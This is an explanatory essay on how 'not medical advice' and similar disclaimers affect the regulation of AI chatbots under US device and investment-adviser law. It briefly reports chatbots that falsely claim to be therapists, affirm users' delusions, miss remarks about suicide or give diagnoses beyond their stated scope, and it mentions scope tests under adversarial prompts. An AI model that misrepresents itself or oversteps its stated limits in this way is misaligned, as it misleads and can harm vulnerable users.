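# Intended-use disclaimers and the regulation of AI products

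## Disclaimers, intended use and the kinds of oversight they affect

An intended-use disclaimer is a maker's statement that its product is not for a certain use, or that people should not rely on it for that use. Microsoft has promoted its AI assistant Copilot for serious work such as devising business strategy, according to Android Authority's *Microsoft put the same disclaimer on Copilot that a psychic uses* (2026). But Microsoft's terms of use for the standalone Copilot apps and website (2025) described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice.

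Many AI products carry disclaimers such as "not medical advice", "for wellness only" or "not financial advice". Much product regulation depends on what the maker says a product is for, so these disclaimers may affect whether a company needs a regulator's permission to sell. Finding out whether disclaimers change what users do requires different evidence from finding out whether regulators and courts accept them.

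### Why the stated use can decide the legal category

A regulated category is a class of products or services that carries its own set of legal duties, such as medical devices or investment advice. Whether a product belongs to a category often depends on the purpose for which someone sells it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which are, roughly, articles that their makers intend for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the body by some means other than chemical action. FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* therefore directs makers to identify a product's intended use, meaning its general purpose or function, before checking whether the product is a device.

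This approach is practical because almost anything can be used for a medical purpose (a kitchen spoon can measure cough syrup), and no agency could demand clinical evidence for all of it.

A device's intended use can determine whether its maker must notify the FDA before selling it. The federal rule in eCFR's *§ 890.5975 Therapeutic vibrator* covers electric vibrators for uses such as relaxing muscles and relieving minor aches. It places them in the lowest-risk class of device, and makers can normally sell them without notifying the FDA beforehand. Rapid Release Technologies, a Californian company, had listed its RRT PRO2 massager under that rule, but FDA staff found claims about fibromyalgia, nerve pain, insomnia, digestive disorders and scar tissue in the user's manual and on the company's websites. The resulting warning letter, FDA's *Rapid Release Technologies* (2017), quotes the marketing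 copy at length and raises no objection to how the machine vibrates. The agency concluded that the company was selling the machine for different intended uses and that the exemption no longer applied, and said the company should stop distributing it for those uses.

A similar machine sold for relaxation might get even less FDA oversight than the lowest class of device. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the agency's policy on low-risk products for general health, treats claims to promote relaxation or manage stress as wellness claims. The FDA does not intend to examine whether low-risk products sold only with such claims are devices. Much the same hardware could therefore be in any of three legal positions.

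European law's counterpart to intended use is called intended purpose, and under it the audience can matter as much as the claim. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a paper on patient support chatbots, gives the example "Taking a daily walk can improve overall well-being". This suggestion would typically fall outside the EU's Medical Device Regulation if the chatbot offered it to the general public. But it may count as therapy if the company aims the chatbot at stroke survivors and presents walking as an aid to motor recovery.

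A disclaimer is evidence about a product's intended use, but regulators can weigh other evidence against it. According to the law firm King & Spalding, some commenters in a US rulemaking wanted the FDA to infer intended use from promotional claims alone, and the agency refused.

### Three jobs for one sentence

A disclaimer can do three distinct jobs, often in the same few words.

The first is classification, where a disclaimer helps decide which regulator's rules apply. A statement that an app is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" is in effect addressed to the FDA, and any influence it has comes before anyone is harmed.

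Liability is decided later, after a user has suffered harm and sued. The company can then point to the disclaimer to argue that the user accepted the risk or had no good reason to depend on the product. According to the summary of OpenAI's terms in *Shadow AI in Consumer Health*, users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, to check it for accuracy, and to use it at their sole risk. The company would want a judge to enforce these terms even against users who never read them.

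Most people probably think a disclaimer is meant to warn them. A disclaimer works as a warning if it changes users' behaviour, specifically their reliance, which means acting on a system's output. Reliance differs from the trust people report, since someone may say in a survey that chatbots are unreliable and still take the dose a chatbot suggested. Researchers call it overreliance when a person follows an output that is wrong.

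What counts as a disclaimer depends on the purpose of the definition. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) counted a chatbot's answer as carrying a medical disclaimer only if it explicitly stated the model's limits, such as not being qualified to give medical advice. A suggestion to consult a physician did not count. That rule is sensible for measuring what companies' models disclaim, but "see a doctor about this" might well be a more effective warning than "I am an AI".

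A disclaimer that does one of these jobs may fail at the others. A clause deep in the terms may help a company in court but have no effect on users, because hardly anyone sees it. A prominent banner could make users more careful but fail to keep the product out of device law if the company's advertisements promise a diagnosis. The jobs can also conflict. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval, the strictest form of FDA review, blocks many state-law damages claims over a device's safety. A company whose disclaimer keeps its product out of device law gives up any chance of that protection.

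Companies tend to put liability disclaimers and statements of intended use side by side. *Health Care Without the Hospital*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green of the health versions of ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, finds that the terms for both disclaim liability for the accuracy of health-related answers and state that the products are not for diagnosis or treatment. A court could accept the liability clause while the FDA gave little weight to the statement of purpose, or the reverse.

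### What a maker avoids

Of the regimes at stake, medical device law imposes the heaviest duties, which grow with a device's risk. Sarata's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (2023), a report for the US Congress, explains that even the maker of an elastic bandage must meet general controls such as registration and listing. Moderate-risk devices, such as stethoscopes, also face special controls, and makers of high-risk devices, such as silicone breast implants, must obtain premarket approval. A new kind of device starts in the highest-risk class unless it is substantially equivalent to an existing type or the FDA reclassifies it. Chatbots have few obvious predecessors, so this default could make staying outside device law more valuable to their makers than to makers of familiar devices such as massagers.

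For low-risk wellness products, the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements on registration, premarket notification, labelling, manufacturing quality or incident reporting. Without enforced incident reporting, the agency cannot count on the company to report when a product hurts someone. The FDA also states that coverage by the wellness policy does not show that a product is safe or effective, though a buyer could easily miss this.

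The regulation of financial advice relies more on duties to the client than on product testing. In the United States, a firm that gives investment advice for pay generally has to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission or a state. It also owes its clients duties of care and loyalty, including the duty to disclose conflicts of interest. A company that presents its chatbot as general financial education hopes to avoid these obligations.

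Professional licensing laws let only qualified people practise medicine, psychology or law. A company whose product falls outside these laws needs no licensed person behind its answers and doesn't have to worry about a licensing board. The laws can still apply to a product that the FDA leaves alone. Law360 reported in May 2026 that courts had not yet dealt much with whether a health chatbot is a device needing federal approval or a "wellness" product subject to state laws on the practice of medicine. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* advises companies to consider the risk that a chatbot, including one that offers diet tips and guided meditation, could appear to provide professional services.

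Consumer product safety law covers ordinary household goods. Most need no approval before sale, but makers must report dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Medical devices generally fall outside the commission's authority over consumer products, according to the FDA's wellness policy. A wellness label that keeps a wristband from counting as a device may therefore put it under the commission's authority rather than leave it unregulated. It is much less clear how far that authority extends to software with no hardware attached.

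The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general also enforce the general law against deceptive trade practices, which covers sellers of nearly everything. Under this law, a label cannot move a product into another category. An accurate and visible disclaimer may help a seller by correcting a false impression, but one that contradicts the advertising may add to the case against the company. A seller whose claims hold up avoids penalties, refunds and orders restricting what it may say in future.

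### An accurate limit or a way around the rules

Many disclaimers are true. One of the FDA's examples of a wellness product is software that plays music to "soothe and relax". If its maker adds that the app does not treat anxiety disorders, the disclaimer gives buyers accurate information. Sometimes a maker changes the product to fit the more modest description. *User Involvement in Developing the MYPLAN Mobile Phone Safety Plan App* describes how people who helped design an app for suicidal crises pushed it towards managing everyday distress, which would suit a wider audience. This in effect moved the app away from possible classification as a medical device, and the paper raises the question of whether a parallel medical version might be needed.

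Another argument for letting makers define a limited purpose is that it keeps useful low-risk products on sale. Sarata notes that extra regulatory requirements can make a device so expensive to develop that the maker drops it, but that weak oversight can let unsafe products reach the public. Reason's *The FDA's hands off approach to medical AI is a win* (2026) emphasizes the first problem, arguing that consumers want diagnostic information and can already upload their lab results to ChatGPT.

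The less charitable reading is that the maker sells a regulated function and uses the label to avoid the duties that go with it. *Should Alexa diagnose Alzheimer's?* describes a hypothetical company that sells a home device that monitors speech for signs of cognitive decline, but markets it as a way to track speech patterns and be aware of one's "mental acuity". A family buys it to find out whether a relative is developing dementia, with no assurance from the FDA that the device can tell. The MYPLAN paper cites earlier work by Grundy and colleagues, who found a similar mismatch in real mental health apps. The apps tended to promise easy and rapid improvement in the app store, while their formal disclaimers distanced them from being a medical service. A commentary from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center on ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, calls it plausible that OpenAI wanted to get around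 the definition of a medical device, and adds that a manufacturer's claims about intended use are not enough to do so.

Neither reading fits every label, but it is often possible to tell which one applies without knowing anyone's motives. If a limit is real, the product's advertising, design and actual behaviour should be consistent with it. A company that promotes a use in its marketing but denies it in its terms will find it harder to argue that the limit is real. Some mismatches, however, have more ordinary causes, such as outdated wording. Microsoft told PCMag that the entertainment wording was left over from Copilot's origins as a search companion in Bing, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*.

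The rules themselves may produce the disclaimers. In *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA*, Free the People, an advocacy group hostile to the current system, argues that because the FDA regulates by intent, directly improving a chatbot's ability to diagnose would be a legal risk for its maker. The company then has a reason to leave a popular function alone and keep disclaiming it. Accepting that this incentive exists does not require accepting the group's remedy. A regulator could respond by lowering the cost of review, or by giving less weight to stated intent and more to known use.

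### Narrow wellness apps and general-purpose chatbots

A reviewer can easily check whether a narrow wellness app matches its label. If the app is labeled for coaching breathing exercises, for example, the reviewer can look through its screens and advertisements for anything outside that function, such as a recommendation to change medication.

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI system that its maker offers for any topic. A user can ask it to plan a holiday and then ask it about chest pain, though its maker may never have made a medical claim. The main argument for keeping the chatbot out of device law is that nobody sold it for a medical purpose, so the disclaimer matters less to its classification than one might think. The FDA's general wellness policy is also a poor fit, since it covers only products intended solely for general wellness. The Congressional Research Service's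 *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the updated policy does not specifically address AI-enabled products and that questions remain about generative ones.

Regulation based on intended use can seem to put more oversight on the narrower product. The FDA has cleared a patient-facing app in which a fixed algorithm sets drug doses and a language model handles the conversation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The company made a specific medical claim and went through review for it. Meanwhile, people take a much wider range of medical and psychological questions to general chatbots that the FDA has never reviewed for that use. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* observes that makers of general-purpose models tell people not to use them for clinical decisions, but that the public increasingly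 does so anyway. It is hard to say how much this known use should count as the maker's intention. If it counts fully, almost any capable chatbot becomes a medical device, but if it is ignored, a company can serve millions of patients without review as long as it never calls them patients.

OpenAI lets outside developers build customised versions of ChatGPT and list them in a public store. *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep* reports a search of that store that found more than 1,000 health-related versions. Over half had healthcare professional titles in their names or descriptions, and none had approval from US, European or Australian device regulators. In such cases, the only medical claim may come from an outside developer who had no part in training the model.

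## How US medical device law and the FDA's wellness policy treat the label

US medical device law starts with what the maker intends a product to do, so how much a label matters depends on how the FDA may show that intent.

### The definition of a device and the evidence of intent

The device definition in section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has two parts, one about disease and the other about affecting the structure or any function of the body. The disclaimer "not intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease" addresses only the first part. A chatbot sold to help people sleep arguably affects a function of the body whether or not anyone mentions insomnia, so its maker needs more than the disclaimer to stay outside the definition. Congress provided that in 2016 by excluding healthy-lifestyle software.

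Under 21 CFR 801.4, a product's intended use is the objective intent of the people legally responsible for its labelling. "Objective" means the FDA relies on outward evidence and doesn't have to prove what executives privately thought. It also means users cannot create the intent by themselves.

The regulation allows several kinds of evidence. The most obvious is what the firm and its representatives say in labels, advertisements, and oral or written statements. The FDA may also look at the product's design or composition and at the circumstances in which the firm distributes it. Those circumstances can include the firm's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose that doesn't appear in its labels or advertisements.

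The FDA took six years to settle the current text. It proposed a revision in 2015, issued a final version in 2017 that never took effect, and started again in 2020. In its explanation of the final rule in the Federal Register (2021), the agency refused to look only at promotional claims because the statute uses the word "intended" and not "claimed", as four dissenting Supreme Court justices pointed out in a tobacco case in 2000. It also relied on a 1976 House report on device law that allowed the government to consider how people use a product. Neither a dissent nor a committee report binds a court, and the majority in the tobacco case did not decide the question. But courts have sometimes disregarded a label that a seller's conduct contradicted.

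Some commenters objected to using a product's design as evidence of its intended use, but the FDA kept it. For a chatbot, relevant design choices might include training the model on therapy transcripts, building in a depression questionnaire or connecting it to medical records. If a company did all this and added a "not medical advice" label, the design would still be evidence of a medical purpose. A general model's ability to discuss depression is much weaker evidence if it comes only from training on text about a wide range of subjects.

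The 2021 text also limits what the FDA may infer from a firm's knowledge. Doctors often use authorised devices in ways that the FDA has not reviewed, which is called off-label use. The FDA may not conclude that a firm intends such a use solely because the firm knows that health care providers prescribe or use its device that way. This limit gives chatbot companies less protection than it might seem to, because it concerns health care providers' use of devices that the FDA has approved, cleared, otherwise authorised or exempted from premarket notification. A general-purpose chatbot has no authorised medical use, and most of the people who ask it about their symptoms are not clinicians.

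The FDA can therefore use a chatbot company's knowledge of medical use as evidence of intended use, though that knowledge may not be enough on its own. A company's published statistics on health questions would probably matter more in a dispute if the company had also built features for those questions.

### Software that Congress took out of device law

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed several kinds of software function from the definition of a device. The most important for wellness labels is in section 520(o)(1)(B), which excludes software that its maker intends for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, if it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition. An app sold only for relaxation is therefore not a device, even if relaxation is a function of the body.

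Congress attached no risk condition to the exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software. For some other kinds of excluded software, including decision support for clinicians, the FDA can bring a function back into device law if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely. Congress did not give it that power here. If a chatbot falls within the exclusion, the FDA cannot regulate it as a device even when its conversations hurt people. Any dispute would be over whether the chatbot is in fact unrelated to disease.

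The exclusion for clinical decision support, section 520(o)(1)(E), has four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must display or analyse medical information. Its recommendations must go to a health care professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

A chatbot for patients generally does not qualify for the decision-support exclusion because its user is not a professional. Adding citations to the answers would not fix this, since the exclusion assumes a reader with the training to judge them, and a line such as "for informational purposes only" would not change who is reading. In its updated decision-support guidance of January 2026, the FDA considers whether software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's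 *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A chatbot that does not qualify loses only this one exemption, and the FDA would still have to show a medical intended use to treat it as a device.

### The wellness guidance of January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2019 guidance on general wellness products. The new guidance explains how the agency interprets the healthy-lifestyle exclusion. It also covers low-risk products that may still legally be devices, but for which the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements. Guidance does not bind the agency, so the FDA can change that policy by revising the document.

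The FDA's wellness policy covers products that their makers intend only for general wellness and that present a low risk to users and other people.

The FDA accepts two categories of wellness claim. The first covers general health claims that mention no disease, such as managing stress, tracking sleep, boosting self-esteem or improving concentration. The second covers claims that name a chronic disease, but only to say that a healthy lifestyle may help reduce its risk or help someone live well with it. The link between lifestyle and disease must also be generally accepted, as shown by peer-reviewed publications or statements from professional medical bodies. For example, the FDA accepts "Promotes physical activity, which may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure" but not a claim to treat obesity.

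The 2026 version also sets conditions for wearables that estimate bodily values such as blood pressure, oxygen saturation or glucose without piercing the skin:

- The technology must not need specific regulatory controls to be safe.
- The maker must not intend the readings for diagnosis or treatment, or as a substitute for an authorised device.
- The product must not prompt or guide a specific clinical action.
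- Any values that resemble clinical ones need validation, for instance through the manufacturer's own testing.

One of the FDA's examples is a wristband that reports blood pressure alongside sleep and pulse. This is a shift from 2025, when the agency sent the wearable company WHOOP a warning letter over a blood-pressure feature.

According to MedTech Dive, the glucose sensors that Dexcom sells without a prescription gained a feature based on generative AI in 2024. The feature turns users' data into personalised wellness recommendations, and Dexcom said the feature needed no premarket submission.

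After the sensor conditions comes a list of disqualifying features. A product loses wellness status if its labelling, advertising, user interface or functionality includes any of the following:

- references to specific diseases, clinical conditions or diagnostic thresholds
- alerts or prompts that recommend specific clinical action
- guidance meant to direct treatment
- claims of clinical accuracy, or of equivalence to an authorised device
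- statements that the product is for diagnosing, screening, monitoring or managing a disease

A product may still tell a user that seeing a professional could be helpful, as long as the message names no disease and does not call the reading abnormal.

The list disqualifies products that refer to specific diseases, but elsewhere the guidance allows wellness claims that name migraine, anxiety and type 2 diabetes. The list could be read as applying only to sensor products, because it appears in the passage about them. But its wording refers to products in general, so a cautious lawyer would probably assume that it covers apps too.

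The FDA also expects labelling, including promotional material and instructions, to stay within the stated intended use. This is the guidance's main safeguard against advertising that contradicts the label.

Two of the FDA's worked examples show that a disclaimer can help a product pass the claim test but cannot make risky hardware low-risk. The first is a non-invasive wearable for elite athletes that measures lactate and haemoglobin. Its labelling limits it to fitness and disclaims diagnostic use, and the FDA treats it as a wellness product if its values are validated. The second is a glucose monitor that uses tiny needles and explicitly warns people with diabetes not to use it. The FDA counts the warning in the product's favour when it assesses the claim, but the product still fails because it pierces the skin.

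### A low-risk test written for physical hazards

The FDA considers a product too risky for its wellness policy if it penetrates the skin or mucous membranes, is implanted, or involves an intervention or technology, such as lasers or radiation, that may endanger people unless specific regulatory controls apply. The agency's examples of excluded products are tanning lamps, implants, skin lasers, an electrical brain stimulator sold to improve memory, and a fitness product that draws blood from a vein.

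A chatbot can do harm in ways unlike any of these examples, such as agreeing with a user's delusion, encouraging someone to stop taking a medicine, or missing a remark about suicide. Read literally, the question about interventions is broad enough to cover these harms, because conversation can be an intervention and may well need controls, such as a tested crisis procedure, to be safe for a distressed person. The brain stimulator gives this reading some support, because the FDA excluded it for what the technology does to the user, even though "improves memory" is an acceptable wellness claim.

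But in its example of exercise-tracking software, the FDA acknowledges that the readings could be inaccurate and still concludes that, without disease claims, the technology poses no risk that calls for specific controls. If the same reasoning applies to a chatbot, the risk of bad information also depends on the maker's claims, so a modest label helps the maker on both intended use and risk.

The FDA also recommends checking whether it actively regulates products of the same type. It has a device category for software that delivers behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders, so a reviewer could compare a therapy-like chatbot with those products. But a company that avoids naming a psychiatric disorder can say its chatbot is a different type of product.

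The FDA's wellness guidance covers only low-risk products, but the statutory exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software has no risk requirement. A company whose chatbot was found too risky for the guidance could therefore still argue that it is not a device.

### One chatbot under three wordings

A company could build a chatbot that asks users every evening how they slept and how they feel, then discusses their answers. The company could sell the same code under three descriptions.

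**"Manages stress"** is a general health claim that mentions no disease. The FDA's closest example is the relaxation-music software, which the agency says is not a device function. If the description is accurate, the chatbot is outside device law. Its maker then has no registration, review or incident-reporting duties to the FDA, and a change in enforcement policy would not create any.

A chatbot might be labelled **"Tracks sleep and mood, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety."** The FDA gives nearly this wording as an acceptable claim for software that records sleep, work and exercise. The maker again has no duties in practice, but its legal position is weaker than if the label mentioned no condition. Congress excluded software from the device definition only if it is unrelated to mitigating or treating a condition, and a product that helps people live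 with anxiety is at least arguably related to one. The FDA says that the music, exercise and diet apps in its examples, whose claims mention no disease, are not device functions. For a sunlight-reminder app whose claim mentions skin cancer, it says only that the claim is a wellness claim and the risk is low. The sleep-and-mood chatbot may therefore be a device that the agency has chosen not to regulate.

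The decision questions in the FDA's wellness policy require the words "may help living well with" or "may help to reduce the risk of". If a marketing team shortened the claim to "relieves anxiety", the policy would no longer cover the product.

The FDA lists "helps treat an anxiety disorder" among the claims that are not wellness claims. A chatbot marketed with this claim is a device, and its maker would ordinarily need FDA authorisation before selling it, with evidence that it works. A "not a medical device" notice in the footer would do very little to offset such an explicit treatment claim.

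The position changes if the chatbot's answers name diseases. A maker might advertise only stress management, but when a user describes weeks of worry, the chatbot replies that this sounds like generalised anxiety disorder and suggests asking a doctor about medication. Studies of deployed chatbots have found device-like answers like this. On the broad reading of the disqualifying list, the chatbot would lose the protection of the wellness policy despite its label, because the reply is part of the product's functionality, refers to a specific condition and may count as treatment guidance.

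Losing that protection would not automatically make the product a device. The FDA would return to the evidence of intent, and the company could argue that a generated sentence is not its own statement and that it never designed the chatbot to diagnose. That argument would be stronger for a single odd reply than for replies the chatbot gave every day with the company's knowledge. The second wording is also harder to assess because the approved claim itself names anxiety.

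The list could also discourage useful answers. A vague suggestion that a professional might help is safe for the maker, but a reply that identifies signs of severe depression and tells the user to go to an emergency department names a condition and recommends a specific action, both of which are on the list. The FDA seems unlikely to pursue a company for a crisis message, but the guidance contains no exception for one.

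### The advisory committee and the missing authorisations

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice does not bind the agency, discussed mental health chatbots at a meeting in November 2025. In a document on the subject, the FDA described growing demand for "AI therapists" that offer therapy-like conversation and sometimes diagnosis, with or without a clinician's oversight. The agency distinguished these from general-purpose generative AI products.

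Speakers at the meeting also worried about general-purpose products. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, according to MedTech Dive. The outlet also cites a study in *JMIR Mental Health* in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health. Widespread use is only indirect evidence of what a company intends its product to do, but a chatbot that claims to be a therapist contradicts the company's own label.

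The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device as of September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, although it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI component. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* likewise found no sign that the agency had authorised a generative one. In early November, Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) still described a policy on such devices as something the agency planned to develop.

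In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, the app that pairs a conversational language model with a fixed dosing algorithm, according to the consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The agency might not count UpDoc as a generative AI device, because a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions and in 2024 the FDA used the term for devices to which generative AI is integral.

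The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets some companies test generative products and collect real-world data without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. But Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

### The discussion paper of August 2026

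On 18 August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The agency states on the paper's web page that the paper is not guidance and does not change policy. It also leaves open whether the paper's ideas would need new legal powers.

The centre of the paper is a framework with two axes. One axis measures what a function does and how independently. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four positions along it:

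1. information that does not direct the user, such as a risk score for future heart trouble
2. information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
3. action under a clinician's supervision
4. fully autonomous action

The other axis measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the software acts with the same independence in both. For software that only gives information, Innolitics ranks advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy low and advice on adjusting insulin high.

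The most important idea for labels is that an output can be more or less directive. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should". The FDA also considers whether "talk to your doctor" makes an answer any less directive. Innolitics reports that the phrase does not help, Hall Render that it may not, and Crowell & Moring that the agency is still considering the question. The more tentative accounts are probably safer, because the FDA's paper is a request for comment.

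The FDA raises the possibility that functions for patients carry more risk than those for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. It also wants to assess conversations over many turns, since a chat can begin with general information and end with instructions. A disclaimer at the start of such a chat would describe only its first few messages.

The FDA is considering a premarket review process modelled on the training and licensing of clinicians, with benchmark tests followed by checks in realistic or real clinical use. According to Innolitics, one proposed test would measure whether a device stays within its scope under adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation and long conversations. A device that refused too much would also fail. Makers would then have to demonstrate that a device keeps to its limits on use, whereas the maker of an unreviewed chatbot only has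 to state them.

The FDA also asks about agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks or use outside tools. Some of their health care work, such as coordinating appointments, writing clinical notes or contacting patients, may fall outside device law, but an agent that controls another medical device or takes clinically significant action could be covered. The agency proposes no separate framework for agents but asks whether their autonomy calls for extra evaluation. Under the two-axis framework, an agent that acts on a patient's care would, regardless of its label, rank higher than a chatbot that only talks.

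All of this applies only to products that are already devices. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the framework does not help a developer decide whether a function is a device. The FDA acknowledges only that some or all of the generative tools now spreading through health care may not be a focus of its oversight. The FDA's paper therefore does not tell the company behind a general-purpose chatbot whether its product is covered.

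Crowell & Moring advises companies that have classed their tools as outside the FDA's jurisdiction to reconsider that decision, especially for patient-facing tools presented as educational. The firm expects the agency to give substance and context more weight than labels. This is a reasonable reading of the risk framework, but it predicts a later policy, and law firms have some interest in recommending a fresh review. Covington notes that the FDA took a similar path for AI devices in general, starting with a discussion paper in 2019, and that the main guidance followed years later.

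### What industry, doctors and patient advocates want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The commenters disagree about how far device law should reach, who should be responsible for errors, and how much evidence makers should need before they sell their products.

Business groups want the definition of a device to stay unchanged. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis approach but asks the agency not to apply the word "device" to tools outside the statutory definition. The Chamber warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and let other countries take the lead in medical AI. Its members include companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose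 systems underneath most chatbots, and these companies have the most to lose from a wider definition.

Developers who already expect FDA review care more about the timing of evidence. Innolitics argues in its blog post that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one population, and that the cost of the study can bankrupt a company before the product reaches the market. It prefers lighter review followed by continuous monitoring, a trade that the FDA raises in the paper. In the commentary *Regulating a Moving Target*, regulatory specialist Lenz (2026) observes that the device centre has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. Lenz also thinks the FDA skipped the earlier question of how a maker should specify, before testing, what a generative device must do.

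Health care providers are most concerned with who is responsible for AI devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. Chatbot terms that tell users to check every answer leave that evaluation to users instead. If doctors say they are poorly placed to evaluate these tools, the case for leaving it to patients is even weaker. According to its own summary, the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, asked for oversight that is proportionate to risk, protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

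Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that AI companions and chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers commercial chatbots outside the FDA's remit one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Owens also welcomed the attention to monitoring after sale, where current standards seem too loose.

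Abinader's proposal would greatly reduce the label's effect on classification. Because the device definition in section 201(h) depends on intended use, a rule covering chatbots regardless of their purpose would probably need an act of Congress. Without one, the FDA could still give more weight to a product's design and known use as evidence of intent, which its 2021 regulation already allows.

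## Financial advice and consumer product safety rules

A disclaimer has less influence under investment advice law than under medical device law, which depends on what a maker intends its product to do. Investment advice law depends mostly on what a firm does for money.

### Who counts as an investment adviser in the United States

The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone who is paid to advise others, as a business, on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. It also covers people who regularly issue analyses of securities for pay. The definition does not depend on what the adviser calls the advice, so a company that sells personal stock picks meets it even if it prints "not financial advice" under each pick.

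The Act covers advice about securities, such as shares, bonds and fund units, so a chatbot that only helps people budget is outside it. According to PLI, a US provider of legal training, the person who receives the advice need not pay for it, as long as the adviser gets compensation from some source. A free chatbot that earns referral fees from brokers would probably meet this requirement. A flat subscription to a general assistant is harder to classify, because it covers recipes and computer code as well as stock tips.

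Makers of general-purpose chatbots have the most room to argue over whether they are in the "business" of giving investment advice. In a 1987 release, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treated any one of three facts as enough to meet this test: presenting oneself as an adviser, charging a definable sum for the advice, or giving specific investment advice more than rarely. A disclaimer helps only with the first. A chatbot that recommends particular funds thousands of times a day would meet the third whatever its label. The Investment Advisers Act excuses incidental advice only for listed occupations (lawyers, accountants, engineers, teachers and brokers), so a software company could not use that exception by arguing that advice is a tiny part of its service.

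### Lowe v. SEC and the publisher's exclusion

The Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers, news magazines and financial publications of general and regular circulation. The leading case on this exclusion is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985).

Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory firm until the SEC revoked its registration in 1981, after he was convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's funds. He kept publishing investment newsletters, which combined general market commentary with specific recommendations to buy, sell or hold stocks and bullion. The SEC sued to stop him, and the Court of Appeals sided with the agency, holding that the Investment Advisers Act does not distinguish person-to-person advice from impersonal advice in publications, according to the case report on Justia.

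The Supreme Court reversed that decision. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Lowe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Court, concluded that Congress had meant to regulate person-to-person advice, not advice in general periodicals. The Court took "genuine" to mean disinterested commentary, not promotion by a paid tout, and "regular" to mean that the publisher does not time issues to market events. The exclusion presumptively applies as long as the communications remain entirely impersonal.

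Publishers are exempt because they have much less opportunity than advisers to abuse a client's trust. An adviser learns about a client's affairs, wins the client's confidence and sometimes controls the client's money, and can abuse all three, while a newsletter writer sends the same text to every subscriber. Requiring publishers to register would also raise a free-speech problem, and three justices would have decided the case on that ground.

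Lowe's newsletters contained explicit buy recommendations and were still exempt. A newsletter like Lowe's therefore does not need a "not financial advice" line to stay outside the Act, and the line does not exempt someone who advises clients individually.

When a user uploads a brokerage statement to a chatbot and asks what to sell, the reply depends on that person's holdings, age and debts, and nobody else receives it, so it is hard to call it a publication of general circulation. It is also not regular in the Court's sense, because it arrives whenever the user asks, possibly during a market fall. The company's best argument is probably that every user gets the same model and supplies the personal facts, much as a newspaper reader applies a printed table to their own savings. That argument suits a simple calculator but is much weaker when the software picks out the relevant facts and makes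 the judgement.

In *SEC v. Park* (2000), the SEC sued the operator of a partly impersonal internet stock-picking service known as Tokyo Joe. He argued that he was not an adviser because he gave no personalised advice, but a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss the case. Automating the advice does not seem to avoid regulation either. Robo-advisers, companies whose software builds portfolios from a questionnaire, normally register as advisers, and SEC staff told them in 2017 that they owe clients the same duties as other advisers.

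### Why an adviser cannot disclaim its duties

Section 215 of the Act voids any contract provision that binds a person to waive compliance with the Act. Without that rule, every adviser could put a waiver in its standard contract, and clients who knew less would sign it.

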